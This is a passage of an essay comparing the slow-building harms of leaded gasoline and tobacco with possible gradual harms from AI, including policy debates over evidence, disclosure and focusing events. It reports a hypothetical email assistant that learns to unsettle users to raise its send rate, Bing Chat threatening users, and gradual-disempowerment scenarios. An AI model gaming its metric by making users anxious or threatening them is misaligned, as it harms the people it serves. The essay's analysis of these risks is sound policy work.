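# How slow-building harms from leaded gasoline and tobacco eventually triggered action, and what that suggests about AI

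## Two harms that took decades to stop

Leaded gasoline and cigarettes both injured very large numbers of people in the United States for decades before the government restricted them. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first limited its lead content in 1973. Cigarette smoking rose, with a few dips, from 1900 until the early 1960s, and Congress first required a health warning on packs in 1965.

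Leaded gasoline and tobacco both did slow-building harm, which accumulates gradually across many people without a single event, such as a plane crash, to reveal it. Nobody could name the day car exhaust began to lower children's test scores, or identify the cigarette that gave a man cancer. Someone has to look for this kind of harm to find it, usually with statistics.

### How exhaust lead reached children

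Tetraethyl lead is a liquid compound that refiners added to gasoline to stop engine knock. A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more power from the same fuel, but past a certain pressure some of the mixture ignites on its own before the flame reaches it, and the engine rattles and loses power. Researchers at General Motors discovered in December 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead prevents this. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) puts the dose at two to four grams a gallon, at a cost of about a penny. The additive let carmakers build the high-compression engines that, according to *Lead Poisoning* (Lewis, 1985), dominated the American industry until the early 1970s.

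Burning gasoline did not destroy the lead in it, and most of the lead left through the tailpipe as small particles. American cars emitted 200,000 tons of lead a year in the early 1970s, mostly in cities, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009) by Bridbord and Hanson, who had drafted the 1973 limit as young EPA employees. People breathed in some of this lead. Much of the rest settled, the coarser particles close to the road, and it built up in yards and roadsides year after year because soil holds lead very strongly. Small children play on the ground and put their hands in their mouths. *Children's Blood Lead Seasonality in Flint, Michigan (USA)* reports that they absorb up to half of the lead they swallow.

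Doctors measure lead exposure by the blood lead level, the micrograms (millionths of a gram) of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood, written µg/dL. Blood holds only about 1 percent of the body's lead at any time, while bone holds about 70 percent of a child's. The blood lead level mainly reflects recent exposure, but it also reflects older exposure because bone releases some of its lead back into the blood. EPA (2024), in a review of the science on lead, reports that American children aged one to five averaged 15.2 µg/dL in a national survey from 1976 to 1980, and that 99.8 percent were above 5 µg/dL. By 2011 to 2016, the average was 0.8 µg/dL.

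A child with a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL usually looks healthy. The colic, anaemia and brain damage that physicians knew as lead poisoning appeared at around 60 to 80 µg/dL and above, and before 1970 health officials did not consider a child with a level below 60 unduly exposed. They lowered that threshold to 40 in 1971, 30 in 1978, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991, as researchers found subtler effects at lower levels.

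Those subtler effects are lower scores on intelligence tests and worse attention. EPA now judges that lead causes both, and finds no level below which it stops affecting children's development. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies that had followed them from birth or infancy, and related their blood lead to their IQ scores. After adjustment for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight and the quality of the home, a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 30 µg/dL was associated with a loss of 6.9 IQ points. More than half of that loss, 3.9 points, came between 2.4 and 10 µg/dL, a range below every official limit of the previous decades.

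No doctor could have found such a loss in a single patient. A child who would have scored 104 without lead might score 99 with it, but many healthy children score 99, and nobody can rerun the same childhood without the lead. Researchers can detect the loss only by comparing exposed people with a group that had less exposure or none. Such a group was hard to find for lead. In the late 1970s, only about two in a thousand young American children had blood lead levels at or below 5 µg/dL, so researchers had to compare children who had taken in a lot of lead with children who had taken in somewhat less.

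A loss too small to notice in one child can be large across a population. *A Strategy for Comparing the Contributions of Environmental Chemicals* (Bellinger, 2011) estimates the total by multiplying the IQ points each affected child loses by the number of children affected. A child with a brain tumour loses about 12 points, but brain tumours are rare, so the total for American children up to the age of five is roughly 37,000 points. Even at the much lower lead levels of 2005 and 2006, the average child lost a little under one point to lead, which adds up to about 23 million points for the same age group. The half of children with the least lead in their blood lost only about a third of a point each, but together they lost more than the 2 percent with the most. Bellinger warns that these are rough estimates, but the totals for lead and brain tumours are so far apart that even large errors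 would probably not change which is greater.

A small drop in a population's average IQ also causes a large rise in the number of people with very low scores. *Thyroid-Disrupting Chemicals*, a review that uses lead as an illustration, estimates that an average blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in toddlers would lower a population's IQ by at least five points and increase the number of people who score below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, by 57 percent. For a five-point drop, the textbook bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, gives a bigger rise, from about 2.3 percent of people to 4.8 percent. Parents and teachers would have met many of these additional children but had no way of telling which children scored below 70 because of lead.

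### How cigarettes spread, and why the cancers came later

Until the late nineteenth century most tobacco users chewed it, took it as snuff, or smoked pipes and cigars. Machines changed that. James Bonsack patented a cigarette roller in 1881 that came to work at 40 times the speed of a skilled hand, and after the manufacturer James Duke installed two of them in 1884, his cost per cigarette fell to a sixth within a decade. The Surgeon General's *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States*, from 2000, follows the product from there into the army's daily ration in 1918 and to more than half of all tobacco use by the 1930s. (The surgeon general is the US government's chief spokesman on public health.)

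New blends and curing methods mattered as much as price, because they let smokers inhale the smoke into their lungs. Safety matches made cigarettes easy to light, and national advertising reached men first and then, from the 1920s, women. Americans smoked 54 cigarettes per person in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, according to the CDC. By 1964, just over half of American men and about a third of women smoked, according to the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014).

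Hardly any of these people fell seriously ill soon after they started smoking. The latency, or time between exposure and harm, is about 20 to 30 years for lung cancer caused by smoking. Tobacco smoke contains chemicals that damage the DNA of cells in the lining of the airways. A cancer starts only after a single cell has collected several particular faults in its DNA, which normally takes many years of smoking. The tumour then takes more years to grow large enough to cause symptoms.

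National figures show the same lag. In 1930, when smoking cigarettes was already a mass habit, lung cancer killed 4.9 of every 100,000 American men. By 1990 it killed 75.6, according to the CDC's *Tobacco Use* (1999). Cigarette consumption peaked in the early 1960s, but the men's death rate didn't peak until around 1990. Alton Ochsner, a chest surgeon, recalled that as a medical student he attended a lung cancer autopsy because the disease was so rare, but a few decades later he had many patients with it.

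A habit that causes disease only after many years looks safer than it is while it spreads. An observer in the 1920s could see millions of cigarette smokers and very little lung cancer. When the deaths did climb, physicians had reasonable grounds to wonder whether something else was the cause, such as road tar or vehicle exhaust, or whether they were just getting better at diagnosis. The same delay can make action look ineffective, because the disease keeps appearing after a society acts. If every American smoker had quit in 1963, doctors would still have spent years treating cancers from the cigarettes of the 1940s.

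The harms from the two products escaped notice for different reasons. Smoking greatly increased a person's risk of lung cancer, but the cancer took decades to appear. Lead did its damage in the first years of life, but the damage was slight in any one child and nearly every child had some.

### The two timelines

Much of what happened next depended on the burden of proof, meaning whether the maker had to show that a product was safe or critics had to show that it was harmful. Before leaded gasoline went on sale, the US Public Health Service asked whether it might be a serious menace to health. Thomas Midgley, who led the work at General Motors, replied that the company had considered the matter very seriously but had no experimental data. Sales began anyway in February 1923.

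Sales of leaded gasoline stopped for a while in 1925, after workers who made the additive went mad and died in 1924. Their deaths were a focusing event, a sudden and widely reported event that draws public and political attention to a problem. The surgeon general gave an expert panel seven months to investigate. Lewis recounts that the panel complained this was too short for detectable lead poisoning to develop, but still found "no good grounds" for a ban. If the makers had been required to prove the additive safe, the same thin evidence would have kept it off the market. Cigarette makers did not have to prove safety before selling either.

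The table gives the main dates. It specifies "National rule" because none of the early city and state bans lasted. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded gasoline in the 1920s, and fifteen states passed some kind of cigarette ban in the first two decades of the century, largely on moral grounds.

| | Leaded gasoline (US) | Cigarettes (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1923: first sales | 1884: Duke begins machine production |
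| First serious warning | 1920s: scientists write to General Motors from 1922; sales stop briefly in 1925 | 1938–39: researchers link smoking to shorter lives and suspect it in lung cancer |
| First strong evidence | 1965: lead in the air far above natural levels; 1979: lower IQ at fairly low exposure | 1950: large studies of lung cancer patients; 1964: the surgeon general's report names smoking as a cause |
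| First binding national rule | 1973: limits on lead in all gasoline | 1965: warning label becomes law; 1971: broadcast advertising ends |
| Decisive decline | 1986: limit of 0.10 grams a gallon; 1996: ban for road vehicles (last country: 2021) | Yearly falls from 1973; about half the peak by 1998, when the states and the manufacturers reached a national settlement |

The order of the dates differs between the columns. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published his estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. This established the pollution but not its effect on people. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of IQ loss at fairly low exposure to 1979, six years after the EPA's first limits. So regulators acted on lead before scientists had good evidence of the harm for which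 it is now best known. The cigarette label law, by contrast, came 15 years after the studies of 1950, and the label told smokers only that cigarettes "may be hazardous" to their health.

Exposure also continued long after the first rule. EPA (1973) announced a phase-down that would cut the lead allowed in gasoline by 60 to 65 percent, but litigation delayed its start by two years. EPA (1985) cut the remaining allowance by about 90 percent from the beginning of 1986. By 1995 leaded fuel was down to 0.6 percent of gasoline sales, according to EPA (1996). The ban that took effect the next January covered road vehicles but exempted aircraft, farm machinery and racing cars. In 2002 drivers in 117 countries could still buy leaded fuel. Algeria, the last of them, stopped selling it in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

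Smoking declined more slowly and has not ended. In the Surgeon General's data, cigarette consumption per adult has dropped every year since 1973. It fell from a peak of around 4,400 cigarettes a year to about 1,200 in 2012, when roughly one American adult in five still smoked.

People compare these cases with artificial intelligence because some of its harms may also be gradual. If relying on a chatbot slowly weakens a skill or makes lonely people a little lonelier, the harm could be small for each user but spread across hundreds of millions of people, and there may never be a single alarming event that prompts anyone to investigate.

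## Three readings of the record and what each expects of AI

Some people find the histories of lead and tobacco reassuring about slow-building harm because children's blood lead and smoking eventually fell so far, while others find them alarming because so many decades passed first.

The optimistic reading is that societies catch slow-building harms, and optimists expect existing institutions to deal with AI's slow harms much as they dealt with lead. The pessimistic reading is that societies catch such harms too late, and partly by luck. Pessimists expect AI to cause decades of damage before societies act, or damage that nobody can undo. The conditional reading is that societies catch these harms only under certain conditions, such as when people outside the industry can find out what the product does. On this reading, the outcome for AI depends on whether those conditions are in place.

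### The optimistic reading

People were able to act against leaded gasoline without having foreseen its effects in 1923. Chemists measured lead, epidemiologists compared groups of people, agencies wrote rules, legislators voted and smokers quit. Their methods also work on other problems. If those methods can detect a harm as hard to see as the loss of a few IQ points, an optimist can argue, AI mostly needs the same institutions to be working well. Restricting AI before anyone knows what harm it does could mean restricting the wrong thing and losing the benefits as well.

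The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. But they argue that AI's benefits and harms come from its use rather than its invention, and that use spreads slowly because someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around it. If AI spreads over decades too, employers, courts, regulators and users will have many chances to correct its course.

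Slow spread does not guarantee an early response, though. Cigarettes also spread slowly, but lung cancer takes years to develop, so the damage was hidden as smoking spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to notice, absorb and correct harms instead of restricting a technology in advance. They take the idea from Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who in 2017 compared four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution come before any harm, and liability comes after it, when injured people sue. With resilience, people prepare before any harm occurs so that they can limit the damage afterwards. In practice this means early warning systems, duties to report accidents, protection for whistleblowers, public money for research on risks, more technical expertise in government and a healthy free press. Narayanan and Kapoor think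 most resilience policies would help however AI develops. They admit that a few, such as encouraging companies to release their models openly, could make a superintelligent system (a hypothetical AI far more capable than people) harder to control.

They also cite American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines, where companies once competed by cutting corners on safety because workers and customers bore the cost. Regulation ended this competition by making the companies bear the cost instead.

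These dangers were mostly visible, however. When a factory burns down, everyone knows that something has gone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a harder case, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Tracing harm to a faulty product is fairly easy after a transport accident but extremely hard with social media, where the research is still contested and regulators have been slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Tracing the harm from leaded gasoline and cigarettes was much more like the social media case, as it is for any slow-building harm.

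Narayanan and Kapoor returned to this kind of harm later in 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that they had presented resilience mainly as a defence against catastrophes and should have been clearer that it also "has an important role in dealing with more diffuse risks". Their reason is that people are bad at forecasting the social effects of technology. AI companions and the harm from chatbots that flatter and agree with their users had surprised most observers, while the AI-driven election manipulation that many had predicted had not happened. If forecasts are this poor, a government does better to react quickly than to rely on prediction. The guide does not explain how an early warning system would detect a harm too small for any one user to notice.

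In a still later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against "extraordinary" measures. Such measures typically restrict a technology before anyone has shown harm, put the burden on companies rather than wrongdoers, or bypass normal lawmaking. They cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which would have held back a technology that online banking now depends on. The government eventually rolled them back. But Kapoor and Narayanan also call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming", which is awkward because their optimism relies on ordinary institutions working. They had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame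 decades of accumulated procedure and veto points.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not mention leaded gasoline or tobacco in any of these three essays, so counting them as optimists about this record is an inference from their general argument. An optimist could describe the fall in children's blood lead as an example of resilience, but would also have to explain why it took so long.

### The pessimistic reading

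Critch and Russell (2023), who are worried about AI, use lead regulation as a success story to show what AI lacks. Their paper, *TASRA*, sorts the ways that AI could harm whole societies by who is responsible. They observe that small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health even though nobody could detect the lead in a single meal, and that enough of this damage could break down institutions that depend on mentally healthy people. They say regulation now prevents this: the Food and Drug Administration classifies and tests food, and shops have to keep records. An optimist about AI could accept this account of lead, but when Critch and Russell wrote, no American regulator had similar reach over algorithms, and technology companies mostly followed their own policies.

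One of their invented stories follows a slow-building harm. A company with over a billion users releases an assistant that drafts replies to emails and privately explains why each draft is a good idea. The software learns from how often people send its drafts, and they send more when the explanation makes them nervous, for example by warning that a friend might take offence. So the software gradually gives more of these warnings, and its users become more anxious and more distrustful of one another. Years pass before everyone notices, because the company had measured how much people used the product but never asked them how they felt. The story proves nothing about any real assistant, but it describes a plausible way for the statistic a company watches most to improve while its customers become worse off.

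Companies can also slow the search for evidence of harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demands for more evidence often slow it, and that industries have made such demands for that purpose.

They first argue that the evidence about AI is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers tend to study what they can measure easily, and openly hateful statements are easier to catch than subtle bias in how a model describes people. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Much of the research funding also comes from the industry. In 2020 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that a large majority of the computer science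 academics they examined had at some point worked for or taken funding from a big technology company.

A government that waits for evidence will wait longest when companies don't disclose a harm or researchers find it hard to measure. Slow-building harms are often both undisclosed and hard to measure. Casper and colleagues argue that industries have exploited such waiting before, in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They quote a cancer doctor who 1965 testimony to Congress advised against acting on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They pair this with a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who helped with the company's campaign of denial but later called the demand for scientific proof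 "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The resemblance in wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because an honest person who is unsure about AI and a lobbyist playing for time would both ask for more research. Internal documents exposed the tobacco companies by showing that the companies' own research had confirmed the danger. Casper and colleagues partly allow for this by describing the people who call for evidence-based AI policy as a diverse group and warning against judging them from quotations taken out of context.

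Other pessimists doubt that the institutions that acted against lead and tobacco will keep working at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people a fair amount of what they want. Nothing guarantees this. People bring it about partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but these systems also serve people because they depend on them. Wages have made up around 60 percent of the US economy for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. A company that neglects people loses workers and customers, and a state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

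Suppose that AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. Companies that keep employing people then lose to those that use AI instead. As wages shrink, people have less power as consumers. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People also can't count on politics or public opinion to correct the economy, because companies that have grown rich from AI can spend money to influence both. In the end, without any AI system plotting against them, humans can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to secure food.

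Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the problem, they might fail to coordinate to stop it, since anyone who holds back loses out to those who do not. People might also see little to object to for a long time. In a milder version of the scenario, the economy grows quickly and most people become richer while their share of influence shrinks, so the usual economic statistics look excellent. Doctors could measure lead in blood, but Kulveit and colleagues list estimating the degree of disempowerment among the research tasks still to do. Two years earlier, Critch and Russell described a similar scenario in which automated companies trade mostly with one another and slowly stop serving people, too gradually for anyone to organise against it in time.

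If this argument is right, the record of lead and tobacco gives little reassurance about AI, because governments and companies still needed the people those products harmed as voters, jurors, workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that even cruel systems in history depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. On the "decisive" hypothesis, this happens in one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions, including disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs. None would be fatal alone, but each weakens public trust, markets or democratic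 institutions, and they make one another worse. Eventually a moderate shock that a healthy society would have survived sets off failures that spread from one system to the next, and civilisation does not recover.

On the accumulative hypothesis, the shock that finally gets everyone's attention also does the irreparable damage, so it would be useless as a focusing event. By contrast, the deaths of workers in 1924 drew attention to leaded gasoline while most of the damage still lay ahead. Kasirzadeh does not try to estimate where the breaking point lies, so we can't use the hypothesis to judge how close a society is to it.

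Critics have questioned both scenarios, which are mainly arguments about what could happen rather than measurements of what has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about gradual social damage, and say that it matters far more than sudden catastrophe if AI is a normal technology. But they think it is unlikely to threaten human survival, and they point out that Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they worry about ordinary commercial use. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues together, and points out that gradual scenarios like theirs assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Interruption is possible for some technologies, since sales of leaded gasoline and cigarettes grew for decades and then fell under pressure from law and public opinion,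 but it may not be possible for a technology that has made people's cooperation unnecessary.

### The conditional reading

In September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics and policy experts how the state should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that request, deals with the most capable general-purpose models. It uses tobacco as one of its main historical cases and draws from it an argument about conditions.

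On this reading, a company usually knows more about its product's risks than anyone else and has a financial reason to promote the product. If nobody can make it share what it knows, customers and lawmakers will misjudge the danger, and the rules will come late or be too weak. Tobacco companies' own research found that smoking was harmful, but they disputed those findings in public until lawsuits brought the documents to light. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should require AI companies to disclose their risk assessments and research findings. They think disclosure alone is not enough, because a company can distort public understanding even when good evidence is available. Independent evaluators therefore need to be able to check companies' claims. Whistleblowers need legal protection, and people need somewhere to report harm that appears after a product's release.

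A 2024 index scored 14 major AI developers on how much they disclosed. They averaged 31 percent for explaining how they reduce risks and 15 percent for information about how people use their models and with what effect. The second score was the lowest in any category, and a slow-building harm would show up in effects on users.

Regulation has worked well under other conditions, and Bommasani and colleagues give pesticides, building codes and seat belts as examples. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, despite the car industry's opposition. Cars worked as well as before, and American carmakers did not fall behind foreign ones. The early internet went less well, and it shows that a focusing event is not sufficient either. In 1988 a student's program spread out of control and disabled or compromised 5 to 10 percent of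 all connected machines within a day. Newspapers covered it widely and a court convicted the student, but the security weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to fix once businesses had built on them.

Bommasani and colleagues themselves ask how far the comparison with tobacco holds. They say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks that commit them to act if a model reaches certain danger levels, though it is not yet clear whether they will keep those commitments. Some people who commented on a draft went further and argued that AI companies already cooperate on safety much more than tobacco companies did. But the argument for disclosure applies even to companies that act in good faith. If a well-meaning company tests whether its model can help build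 a weapon but never checks whether it makes lonely people lonelier, no one will know about the second harm.

Bommasani and colleagues mention two further differences between tobacco and AI. A country can regulate its own cigarette market fairly well, despite some smuggling, but software crosses borders easily. Smokers can also greatly reduce their own risk by quitting, while nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. Leaded gasoline is closer to AI in this second respect, because people who never drove still breathed the exhaust.

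The history of lead also shows a gap in the case for disclosure. General Motors had no experimental data on the safety of tetraethyl lead when sales began, so a law that forced it to publish its findings would have given the public no such data. Someone would first have had to make the company do the research, or do it independently. With tobacco, the delay continued after the central fact was public, so hidden company research cannot be the whole reason for it. Cigarette consumption per adult did not begin its unbroken decline until nine years after the surgeon general's report.

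### How much evidence should come before regulation?

Pessimists and supporters of the conditional reading have argued directly about when governments should act. They disagree partly about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), which Rishi Bommasani wrote with 16 other researchers before he worked on the California report. In the passage that Casper and colleagues quote, Bommasani and his co-authors say that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". To work towards this, they propose listing the ways AI could do harm, studying how much risk it adds in each case, listing possible policies, and planning in advance which policy would suit which circumstances.

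The position is more moderate than its critics sometimes make it sound, because it sets a high bar only for measures that commit a government heavily. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for incident reporting, outside testing of models and continued monitoring, all of which produce evidence. It also makes sense to want proof before imposing a burdensome rule, since a mistaken one can take away real benefits and is often hard to repeal.

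Casper and colleagues object that the four proposals are too vague to tell when they have been met, so an opponent of regulation could always say that the work is unfinished. They add that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies that AI regulation might affect. The article's authors later added a note that some of them had other affiliations, but did not name the companies. These ties are a good reason to read the article's argument closely, though they do not make it wrong.

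Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, as a ban on an ingredient does for food, and process rules, which limit how a developer goes about it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think that the less anyone knows, the stronger the case for process rules that make companies register their models, assess the risks, let outsiders check the assessments, monitor the effects after release and report serious incidents. They list 15 such measures, and found that in February 2025 the United States had only one fully in place, a government institute for AI safety.

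Casper and colleagues argue that legally required written records would also give companies a reason to take more care. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent may get hold of the document in a lawsuit. If the law required the records anyway, companies would know that a court might one day read them. Some object that all this would burden developers, but Casper and colleagues answer that the leading companies have already promised to do much of it. Others worry that the information would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that stricter rules were necessary.

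By 2025 the two camps had moved close together. Bommasani and colleagues, five of whom had also signed the 2024 article, wrote in the California report that evidence includes predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. They too recommend rules that generate evidence. Casper and colleagues quote an earlier book by Narayanan and Kapoor as an example of excessive caution about acting, but even Narayanan and Kapoor have since cited that paper and called for "evidence-seeking policies".

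People still disagree about what to do when the evidence has come in but remains unclear. The California report recommends that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people already face from older technology such as search engines. That test is sensible for judging whether a chatbot helps someone build a weapon, but it is much harder to apply to a slow-building harm. To learn whether chatbots make people lonelier than phones and social media already had, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who do not use chatbots, and such people become scarce as a product spreads. A government that insists on a clear answer before acting in effect puts the burden of proof on the critics.

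The panel that examined leaded gasoline in 1925 was uncertain about its harms, and that uncertainty favoured the refiners. A process rule would have let them keep selling the fuel while requiring them to pay for independent studies of people who breathed its exhaust. The three readings depend partly on whether such studies would have found the harm in the 1930s or would have needed methods that did not yet exist.

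### The facts that divide the readings

Several of the disagreements are about matters of fact, and evidence could at least narrow them:

- **Shocks.** If governments acted on lead and tobacco mainly after sudden, alarming events, a harm that never produces such an event could go on indefinitely. Optimists need cases in which patient research was enough.
- **Measurement.** Someone had to be able to detect the damage. It matters whether that ability came from public institutions that were looking for trouble, or from a few stubborn individuals who happened to have the right instrument.
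- **Proof.** How certain were scientists when governments acted, and how much of the remaining doubt had industry manufactured?
- **Coinciding interests.** Carmakers came to need unleaded fuel for catalytic converters, which clean other pollutants out of exhaust and which lead ruins. If that need did most of the work, the removal of lead owes a good deal to luck.
- **Lawsuits and disclosure.** The conditional reading gains support if smoking fell because courts, taxes and smoking bans changed what people knew and did. It loses some if smoking would have fallen anyway once the science was public.
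- **The cost of delay.** A late response is tolerable if most of the damage came after it or could be repaired. If most of the damage was already done, "caught in the end" is a poor description of success.
- **AI itself.** Can researchers measure AI's slow harms, find people to compare and get the data they need from companies? And will the people who are harmed still have enough political and economic power to insist on a remedy?
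- **Speed.** Courts and legislatures may already be responding to AI faster than they did to lead and cigarettes, but the technology may also be spreading faster than either.

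## Did shocking events trigger action?

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that officials always face more problems than they have time for, and that a disaster can move a problem up their list. It usually does so only if it confirms a worry that people already had, and policy changes only if someone has a workable proposal ready while the political mood favours it. Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that hits a particular place or group, and that the public learns of at about the same time as officials do. Powerful interests therefore find it hard to suppress news of the event.

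Gradual lead poisoning has almost none of these features. The factories that made tetraethyl lead, however, produced an event that had all of them.

### The deaths at Bayway

Tetraethyl lead had been killing workers for about a year before the public heard of it. Kovarik counts seven deaths at a General Motors plant in Dayton, Ohio, and a DuPont plant in southern New Jersey between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924, but nobody outside the companies connected them.

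In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's new works at Bayway, New Jersey, began to fall severely ill. Their job included opening the reaction vessels between batches and pushing half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots, which exposed them to the vapour. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that five of the 49 men in the unit died within days and that 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Other counts differ by a few.

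Bayway lay just across the harbour from New York, then the world's largest newspaper market. In *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, Kovarik (1994) found about 124 articles on the controversy in the city's daily papers between 1924 and 1926. Local governments acted quickly, and New York City's ban on leaded gasoline lasted more than three years, but other places soon wavered. In a February letter, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson (1925) complained that New York State's health council had virtually authorised public sale again, barely three months after the deaths.

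The companies argued that leaded gasoline was different from the concentrated tetraethyl lead that had poisoned the Bayway workers, and they were largely correct. The concentrated form passes through the skin and lungs and attacks the brain, and some of the workers had hallucinated insects and snatched at them. Drivers bought gasoline that contained about one part in a thousand, which would not make them hallucinate. Standard Oil told reporters that the men's acute symptoms were "wholly unlike those of chronic lead poisoning such as painters often have".

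Even Henderson, who became the fuel's best-known critic, first worried about the wrong danger. He thought General Motors planned to put undiluted tetraethyl lead in a second tank in every car, as its staff had told him in 1922, and he warned that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could drive passers-by mad. Within days he corrected himself and said the real threat was lead dust from ordinary exhaust, which would poison people slowly. By then the newspapers had already reported on "loony gas", the workers' name for the additive.

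The companies also had a study ready. General Motors had been paying the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust from leaded gasoline. By August 1924, the contract required the bureau to get approval from the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, before publishing anything. The bureau released its findings the day after the fifth Bayway victim died, and the *New York Times* covered them under a headline that included "No Peril to Public Seen in Ethyl Gas." Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, and other scientists had no rival study, but they objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated, so lead dust could not build up as it would in a street or garage.

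### One day in Washington

The scientists kept raising objections through the winter. When Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a national conference for May, *The World*, a New York newspaper, reported that criticism from disinterested scientists, above all Henderson, had prompted it. The deaths led to a federal inquiry only after half a year of argument by people who understood that the public's risk differed from the workers'.

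While the conference was being prepared, Henderson made his best-known prediction. He said that conditions would "grow worse so gradually", and lead poisoning develop so insidiously, that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government woke up. Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, traces these words to a speech to safety engineers on 21 April, although several histories place them at the conference itself. Henderson also said that month that Congress might pass a law if leaded gasoline "kills enough people soon enough to impress the public".

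The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) records a one-day conference on 20 May 1925, though some later accounts give 24 May. Cumming opened by admitting that no federal law let the Public Health Service control the shipment of tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful. Henderson pointed out that the government would have had full authority if gasoline were a food. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had reached the agenda, but no official had the power to adopt a solution.

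Participants spent much of the day on evidence that could not settle the question. Robert Kehoe, a physician who worked with the Ethyl Corporation, had painted leaded gasoline on guinea pigs and left a comparison group untreated. When he analysed the bodies, both groups contained about the same amount of lead. Someone had stored returned cans of the additive in the same room, and dust from the cans had contaminated the untreated animals. Kehoe said the accident had spoiled the experiment. Henderson thought it illustrated what happens when people leave lead lying around.

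Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of selling leaded gasoline to the public should have turned up at least some suspected poisonings. Few people knew that Hayhurst was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. Henderson answered that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would miss a mild case. He had seen this in the hat-making town of Danbury, Connecticut, where doctors failed to recognise mercury poisoning even in men whose hands shook too much to lift a glass of water. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labour group, said that about 20,000 filling stations had sold the fuel, but she had heard of only 30 medical examinations of the people who handled it.

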